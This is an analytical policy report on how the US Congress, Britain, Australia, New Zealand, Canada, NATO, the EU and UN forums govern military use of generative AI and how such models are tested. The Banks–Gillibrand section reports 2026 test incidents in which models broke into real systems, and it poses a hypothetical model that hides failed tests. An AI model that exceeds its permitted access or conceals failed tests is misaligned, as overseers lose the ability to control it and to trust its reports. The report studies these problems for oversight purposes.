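The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so committee members could disagree about whether a given model has reached it.

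The committee must forecast how AI will develop, study how adversaries might use it, and examine how advanced models would affect commanders. It must also propose ways to keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical", and consider whether people could override the AI. An override would be of little use to a headquarters where officers relied on a chatbot's summaries and nobody had read the reports, so the committee would need to ask whether those officers could still work without the chatbot.

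The committee has senior members, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act provides no dedicated staff or budget. The members must meet at least once every three months, so they may meet only three or four times before their report is due. Busy members may send subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle disagreements between their offices. The committee closes at the end of 2027, 11 months after the report is due, and does not have to produce another.

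In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. By 30 June, no public document showed whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so it may still have met the April deadline. The report should clarify this, because the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

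The annual defence act is a likely route for further rules, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, MeriTalk reported. The full House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate's calendar on 15 June. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version.

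On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 NDAA (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Neither chamber had passed it by then, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a temporary funding measure.

| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sections 1533 and 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act | Law |
| Notice to Congress of waivers for autonomous weapons (section 1061 of the same act) | Law |
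| New policy on autonomous weapons | In the House and Senate drafts of summer 2026 |
| Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, wider and faster use of AI agents, competition in AI purchasing | In the drafts of summer 2026 |
| Pilot programme on automated tools to secure AI systems' data | In the final fiscal 2027 text, not yet law |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill on AI contractors | Proposed in October 2026 |

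The drafts show what members of each chamber wanted in the summer, but negotiators often change or drop such provisions. The pilot programme appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which also contains sections on regional test hubs and an alternative route for testing some new equipment.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) drew attention to the Senate committee's draft in July. Basumallik and colleagues compare it with the House committee's draft. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days in Memorandum 11. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version sets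 out a much more detailed policy. It keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address the existing waiver for urgent military need. If the waiver survived, the deputy secretary might be able to set aside the new requirements; otherwise, a commander could have no exception to them in an emergency.

The House wording could apply to more than weapons, because it covers force involving "artificial intelligence-enabled systems". If a model ranked a building as the top target and an officer then ordered a missile strike on it, the Pentagon might need to be able to name that officer. This would make it easier to establish who approved a strike like the one in Minab, but it would not by itself require the officer to check how old the intelligence was.

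### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon to learn more about its suppliers. Vincent describes their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

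Companies would have to describe their security measures and say who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to report suspected sabotage and theft, past evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behaviour by their models. They would certify that this information was still accurate and complete at least every 90 days. They would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

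The 72-hour limit starts at a fairly clear moment, but the seven-day limit gives companies more room to delay. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model sometimes hides failed tests, and the company decides on 1 May that this is material. It could report the problem on 8 May and still comply, even if the Pentagon had fielded the model in April. The regulations could prevent this by also requiring a preliminary report when a company begins an investigation.

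The $100 million threshold has a similar weakness to the 500-user threshold, because a company with a $90 million contract for targeting software would fall below it. How to value a contract is also unclear. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth "up to" $200 million with each of four AI companies. These would qualify by their maximum value but perhaps not by what the Pentagon had spent.

The 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests would probably count as unprompted autonomous actions under the bill. The companies involved were Google, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work, and only Google was among the eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May. The other seven were SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon might therefore have received a compulsory report from only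 one of the three companies involved in the incidents, even though similar models from different suppliers may fail in similar ways.

Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasised insider threats and theft by adversaries. The bill addresses Banks's concerns more directly, because it covers suppliers' security and their models' behaviour. Suppliers often cannot see how the military uses their models, so their reports would not show that a headquarters had started using a chatbot to rank targets. Because the reports would go to the Pentagon, members of Congress would still have to ask for them.

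### What Congress and the public can see

Congress has the most visibility into autonomous weapons, where it has set reporting requirements in three successive defence acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected length. Because any change to the directive requires a briefing, congressional committees may already know whether the Pentagon has finished its overdue revision, even though the public does not.

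Basumallik and colleagues point out that under these rules the Pentagon need not tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and they recommend requiring an update. The rules also apply only to weapons, so the Pentagon has no waiver to report for a model that ranks buildings for a missile strike.

Congress depends mainly on briefings to oversee general-purpose models. Section 1533 requires one within 30 days of the completion of each of its four steps. If the Pentagon finishes the framework late, the briefing will also be late, and if it never finishes, no briefing on that step falls due. A fixed date would work better, because the Pentagon would then have to explain the delay. The section does not require the briefings to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon missed a deadline or met it in private. The same is true of the security reports due under sections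 1512 and 1513.

Classification makes scrutiny even harder. There are good reasons for it, since an adversary who learned which reports a chatbot tends to misread could write more of them. But it also means that few people can notice a weak assessment. A committee member who hears in a classified briefing that a model "performed well" cannot ask an outside statistician whether 300 reworded reports count as 30,000 independent trials.

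The Pentagon could publish totals at little risk. If it announced that it had assessed 60 major systems and nine had fallen short, an adversary would not learn which nine or why. Members of Congress without access to the details could still ask whether those nine remained in use. The 2024 framework followed much the same principle in requiring the Pentagon to publish the number of its waivers each year.

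Undefined terms make it hard for even a member of Congress with full access to show that the Pentagon has broken the law. If the act does not define "governance structures", almost any committee with a written charter might qualify. Members can then criticise the Pentagon's choice without being able to point to a requirement it failed to meet.

Congress can press for answers with tools such as letters, hearings and limits on funds. It can also rely on audits like GAO's survey of ten AI projects. But reports take staff time, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI office is already understaffed. A short annual table of systems, uses, test dates and failures would probably be more useful to Congress than several long strategies.

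### Should Congress write the tests into law?

A precise law would be easier to enforce, but it could soon be out of date. Suppose that in December 2025 Congress had banned from military networks any model able to complete The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network. No model had done so, so the ban would have excluded none. One succeeded by April, and by November a model could break into a much harder network in every attempt. Either the ban would have kept the strongest models from the people who defend military networks, or officials would have waived it so often that it had little effect.

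If suppliers had to reach a required score on a named benchmark, they would train their models for it. Within a year or two almost every model might pass, including models that were unreliable at military tasks, and officials might then treat a pass as proof that a model was safe.

The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, wants the fiscal 2027 act to include robust safeguards for safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Congress could write such safeguards without technical scores. It could require testers to work independently of the office deploying the model and to repeat key tests after each major update, and require a named official to accept the remaining risk. These duties would suit a model released in 2028 as well as one released in 2026. The Pentagon could set the scores in regulations and change them as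 models improve, as long as it reported and explained each change to Congress.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rule Congress writes should expire after one or two years unless members renew it. They also suggest turning parts of Directive 3000.09 into law while keeping a way to waive them. The annual defence act makes both options practical because it gives Congress a regular opportunity to correct a bad rule. However, a divided Congress might let a good rule lapse, so expiry suits numerical thresholds better than lasting duties, such as naming the person responsible for a strike.

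## How other governments and alliances have responded

The British, Australian and New Zealand rules on generative models are policies that defence officials wrote and can change without a vote. In the United States, Congress can at least order the Pentagon to report to it. The table compares the three countries' policies with NATO's. None of the published policies sets a maximum error rate for a generative model.

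| Question | United Kingdom | Australia | New Zealand | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are generative models singled out? | Named in a general AI directive | Frontier models named in a general AI policy | Specific rules for generative tools | Named in the AI strategy |
| Who accepts the risk? | More senior officials for higher risks | One named official at each stage | Chief data and information security officers | Project owners assess themselves |
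| What testing is required? | Tests across the intended conditions and after updates | "Robust" test and evaluation | Users check each output | Certification standard planned |
| Which suppliers are allowed? | No public list; staff may use only approved tools | No public list | Microsoft for all staff; others need approval | Palantir for the Maven system |
| What is published? | Directive, progress report and some ethics panel minutes | The policy | Staff guidance and a risk assessment, on request | Strategy summary and the review board's terms |

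### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called Joint Service Publication 936. The directive covers all AI, including tools that help commanders choose a course of action and personnel software built on large language models. It warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead people into poor decisions. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are exempt if their output carries little risk.

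The directive would cover the intelligence chatbot as a decision support tool. It gives Copilot as an example of an exempt product, but pasting the same forty reports into Copilot would not be a low-risk use, and the officer who did it may be the only person in a position to notice.

For systems under the directive, project teams rate the ethical risk of each use by likelihood and impact. Individual commands and agencies can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a department-wide body, and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary (a top civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure suitable checks exist.

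The level of approval a project needs depends on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, so a project can look safer than it is. Suppose the chatbot drops a crucial warning from one summary in 1,000, and the team's safeguard is an officer who checks every summary. If this check works as intended, the officer catches every omission and no risk remains. But if hurried officers catch only 30% of omissions, seven in every 10,000 summaries still reach the commander without a crucial warning.

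The directive's testing rules are more detailed than anything in the current US presidential memorandum. Teams must test a system across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. The directive sets no pass mark, but it lets teams argue that AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. If analysts drop crucial warnings from 1% of summaries, about 300 trials without such an omission would show that a chatbot probably does no worse. For a rate of one in 10,000, teams would need about 30,000 trials. Comparing AI with the people it replaces also leaves out the risk that a flaw in a shared model would affect every headquarters at once.

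The hardest rule for commercial suppliers to meet is that teams must document the origin of all data used to train and test a system, because developers of frontier models rarely disclose this. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of the best models. However, teams can depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk, and the directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state". In practice, teams probably have to provide only a written explanation, which at least records that the ministry does not know what data the model was trained on.

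### What Britain has put into practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the directive's first year. Seventeen organisations had appointed responsible officers, but the ministry described its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". The biggest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, because the ones with little experience of AI struggled to judge what suppliers were offering.

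The report shows that responsible officers exist, but not whether they have prevented anything. It omits how many AI systems the ministry runs, how many failed a test and how many projects an official stopped. The UK Ministry of Defence has also published records of its outside advisers' work. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) cover briefings by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were carrying out the new policy. The public has not generally had access to the second part of the directive, which contains the risk assessment toolkit.

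For everyday work, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 740* allows staff to use only software, including generative AI tools, that the ministry manages or has approved. Staff who break the rules may face disciplinary action. In April 2026, defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer that officials may use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). Officials remain responsible for the final text.

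Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found through a freedom of information request that the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the models produce. The directive requires products made with AI to carry a label, but the exemption for low-risk office tools may cover many drafts. If the ministry learned that an approved model had been misstating a treaty, it would have no central list of documents to recheck.

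Campaigners want much tighter control. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises official secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The criticism applies more to the directive's enforcement than to its text, which contains dozens of mandatory requirements. The ministry that wants to adopt AI quickly also decides whether it has met those requirements.

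### Frontier models and the fear of a kill switch

Britain's defence leaders want frontier models on networks at every classification level as soon as possible, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They will work with the US government to get access to American models. They also plan to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

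No existing method can do that, because each kind of task needs its own trials. The institute could tell the ministry which models to contain, but it would need military analysts to judge whether a summary had left out something important.

Relying on American models also creates the risk that the United States could cut Britain off. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report anxiety in Westminster about such a "kill switch". A cutoff became easier to imagine in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A British headquarters that depended on the public versions would have lost them until 1 July, while one with a local copy could have kept working, though it might not have received updates.

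Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the armed forces use AI. Testing is already formally mandatory, so the useful change would be a minimum set of tests that no project could skip. They also describe a partnership signed in August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This gives Britain something other than American technology to build on, though it would need more than data to produce a frontier model.

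In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the American alliance. On 2 December, the UK Cabinet Office announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies (*British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Two awards will not replace OpenAI or Google, so a more realistic aim would be to run domestic models for the few tasks that must continue if access to American models is cut off, and to accept some loss of quality in those tasks.

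British forces may also receive the output of American models they have not chosen. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Pentagon's adoption of Grok would affect joint operations. The UK Ministry of Defence replied in *Military Intelligence* (2026) that the United States decides how to manage technology on its own systems. The British directive requires officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before using it. It is less clear how this applies when an American headquarters sends a finished report that Grok helped write. The Biden administration required a warning on intelligence based solely on AI, but President Trump rescinded that rule, so a British officer may not know to ask whether a report relied on AI.

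### Australia's general policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to all AI, "including frontier models", from research to retirement, but sets no extra requirements for frontier models. Its definition of AI covers systems that produce content, recommendations or decisions, so the policy applies to decision support as well as weapons.

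The policy's most distinctive feature is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for a system at its current stage. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls. When the system moves from purchasing into service, the transfer to a new officer must also be recorded. The officer can delegate tasks but stays accountable. An investigator looking into a bad summary should therefore always be able to find one responsible person, which is harder in Britain, where responsibility is more spread out. Unlike the British directive, however, the policy does not require higher risks to be accepted by more senior officials.

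Australia requires "robust Test and Evaluation" without specifying any tests. It also expects AI to perform reliably against "well-defined use cases", which raises the same problem for chatbots as the Pentagon's 2020 reliability principle.

The policy does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, which applies its own ethical framework. This is a significant gap, because such an agency has strong reasons to use frontier models for intelligence and hacking. Parliamentary committees and the auditor-general can examine the department's work, but the policy does not require the department to publish how many AI systems it uses or how they perform.

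### Office assistants in New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand's rules are narrower and easier for staff to follow. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said in reply to an information request that Copilot Chat, a free Microsoft assistant, was the only AI tool it had approved for all personnel. Staff may enter material classified up to RESTRICTED, including some medical information, which the US Marine Corps bars from GenAI.mil. They must check every output before sharing it and declare when they have used the tool in documents or briefings. They need approval from the chief information security officer and support from the chief data officer to use another generative tool for official business.

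The reply included the risk assessment that reviewers had completed in May 2025, four months before the tool reached all staff. They rated the risk as low to moderate. They identified data breaches, unauthorised access and accidental disclosure as harmful events, but not false answers, which the staff guidance warns about. The reviewers relied largely on information Microsoft publishes about its own product. They acknowledged that the defence force's settings might differ from those Microsoft describes, and recommended checking the security controls before going further.

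The defence force later told staff that the tool had gone through a full risk assessment, so it may have made those checks. It also explained that the roll-out was quick only because Copilot Chat inherited the security controls of Microsoft software already in use. Relying on those controls is a sensible shortcut for data security but provides no evidence that the tool is accurate. Mistakes in unclassified work can also reach secret networks, because staff are allowed to transfer the tool's findings there if they follow the same rules on checking.

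The New Zealand Ministry of Defence, a separate civilian agency, has approved the same tool under guidance for the whole public service. The Canadian Department of National Defence's short staff guide, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also approves a Microsoft tool, Copilot, and lists tasks staff must not use it for. Staff may use it to condense a long report, but not to replace a legal or military adviser or to verify critical intelligence. A Canadian officer who asked it which depot to strike first would therefore break a written rule, whereas an officer under the New Zealand guidance would mainly have to check the answer.

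### NATO's principles and its purchase of Maven

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It revised its AI strategy in July 2024. According to NATO (2024), the revision takes account of generative AI and aims both to put the principles into practice and to make members' systems work together. The Center for AI Policy's *NATO Updates AI Strategy and Includes Emphasis on AI Safety* (2024) welcomed the revision's attention to the dangers of generative AI, but Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the alliance had released only a summary with few details.

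NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member country nominates one person, is responsible for putting the principles into practice. In the board's published terms, NATO asks project owners to assess periodically whether they follow the principles. The board is also to write a certification standard, which will be mandatory for NATO's own bodies but optional for member countries.

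This will be a process standard, so it will certify how a team works, not how well its product performs. A team could record its risks, train its users, keep careful test logs and earn the certificate even if its chatbot dropped a warning from one in every hundred summaries. The standard can still help an ally decide whether to trust another country's test results, but not whether those results are good enough.

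NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven, a large AI system, on 25 March 2025, according to its announcement *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system includes large language models and supports intelligence, targeting and planning. NATO took six months to go from a written requirement to a purchase, one of its fastest ever, and expected staff to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement. The announcement gave no test results and did not mention the review board.

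NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) that by August the system was in use across Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The centre was preparing to add the system to the large exercises it directs. These exercises would be a good place to plant known errors and count how many the staff catch. A NATO admiral quoted by Janes said of Maven, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He also called for care over the data going into and out of it.

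NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven AI ties 32 countries to an American supplier. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) points out that NATO made the commitment during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. NATO depends more on Palantir's platform than on any one language model, since the Pentagon was able to replace Claude inside its own version of Maven, whereas replacing the platform would be much harder.

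### What the EU's AI Act still reaches

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states therefore decide for themselves how to test a military chatbot and who accepts the risk. The exemption depends on how the system is used, so if an army lent its chatbot to the police or a civilian relief operation, the act would apply to that use.

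The act also affects armed forces indirectly, because most of the models they use are on sale to the public. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. If a model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it against attacks, work to reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the company also supplies the model to an army.

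A defence ministry could use some of this information. The summary of training data would help a British team document where a model's data came from, although it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions. The information about a model's limits could help testers choose where to start. But the incident reports go to civilian regulators, and the company tests for dangers to the public, not for missing warnings in an intelligence summary. A version built only for an army would probably fall outside the act, so the ministry would need to find out how it differed from the public one.

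### What the UN and the REAIM summits ask of states

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It affirms that international law applies to AI throughout a system's life, encourages states to cooperate, and asks the secretary-general to collect their views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution is not binding, covers military AI in general, and sets no separate duties for generative models.

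The other main process is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, where governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) describes the 20 points put to delegates in Spain, which included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. These points are not binding either, and none of the reported ones deals separately with chatbots.

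Support for the REAIM summit documents has fallen. More than 50 countries endorsed the first and more than 60 the second, in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit, 35 signed at first. RSIS counted 40 signatories in late February, and the official list on REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 by July. Comparisons made soon after the summit therefore exaggerated the fall, but the total is still well below that of 2024.

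Neither the United States nor China signed, although at least one of them had supported each of the earlier documents. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said some other governments hesitated because of tension between Washington and its European allies. The list of signatories partly supports this. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members but not Poland or the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection. New Zealand is also missing. The list does not include reasons, and a country may be absent because it has not yet decided.

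China declined to join the military AI declaration, but its delegate endorsed much of the same language. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that he promised openness, more exchanges with other countries and a contribution to the global governance of military AI. RSIS doubts that there will be another summit and argues that a future one would need to do more than produce another document.

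The summits have had some effect through national policy. Australia wrote its policy settings partly to carry out the commitments it made at the first two summits. The settings provide for a responsible officer, risk controls and a general duty to test, but neither they nor the commitments include a measurable test.

### Why principles are easier to agree than tests

A government can endorse "reliable" AI without changing anything it does. To test a system's reliability, the government must choose a task, a way of grading and a maximum failure rate. Governments that sincerely support reliability could choose different rates. Britain might accept a chatbot that drops a warning from one summary in 1,000 because its own analysts omit warnings more often. Another country might reject the same chatbot because it has better analysts or fewer staff to check the summaries.

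Governments have not settled these choices even for civilian AI, where secrecy is much less of an obstacle. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and EU documents on how to check AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important decisions about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. The paper also describes an experiment in which GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The researchers compared eight configurations, checked the results against human labels and repeated an unchanged configuration five times. This simple task needed several kinds of check even though it had a fixed list of possible answers, which an intelligence summary does not have.

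AI agents make it even harder for countries to agree on a common test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions behind military testing that may not hold for agents, including known inputs and repeatable behaviour. Its proposals include limiting an agent to a defined set of missions and judging the whole sequence of its steps. To share a test of this kind, two countries would also have to agree on the missions, and few governments would tell a rival how they plan to use agents.

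AI models are also hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but a model is a file that somebody can copy onto a disk and carry away. Inspectors could compare hashes to confirm that a military was running the same file that testers had examined. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if even one parameter changes. The comparison would not reveal which instructions, databases or tools the military had connected to the model. Inspectors also could not rule out another model on a network they had never seen.

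A country that let a rival inspect its military AI model would reveal which inputs make the model fail. This is one reason rivals can agree more easily on a statement than on inspections. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country does this.

Without inspections, a government may expect its rival to cheat on an agreement to test AI models. Suppose two rivals each get 3 points if both test their models thoroughly and 2 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 1 point because it fields its models later, and the other gets 4. Each government then gains a point by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both tested than if neither did. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to exceed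 10 points to make testing the better choice.

The example exaggerates the conflict, because untested models also endanger their owners. A government has good reasons to test its models even without a treaty, since an agent might break into its own side's network or a chatbot might lose warnings. An agreement matters more where others bear the harm, as when a model's mistake kills civilians or worsens a nuclear crisis.

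Allies have an easier task than rivals, since they want each other's systems to work and already share some secrets. In their letter, British defence leaders say they plan to look for shared trials with allies. NATO members could start with a common form for reporting results, which would state the exact model version, the task, the number of independent trials, the failures and how often graders disagreed. Each country could apply its own pass mark to the same figures, and thirty-two governments would not have to repeat the same 30,000 trials.
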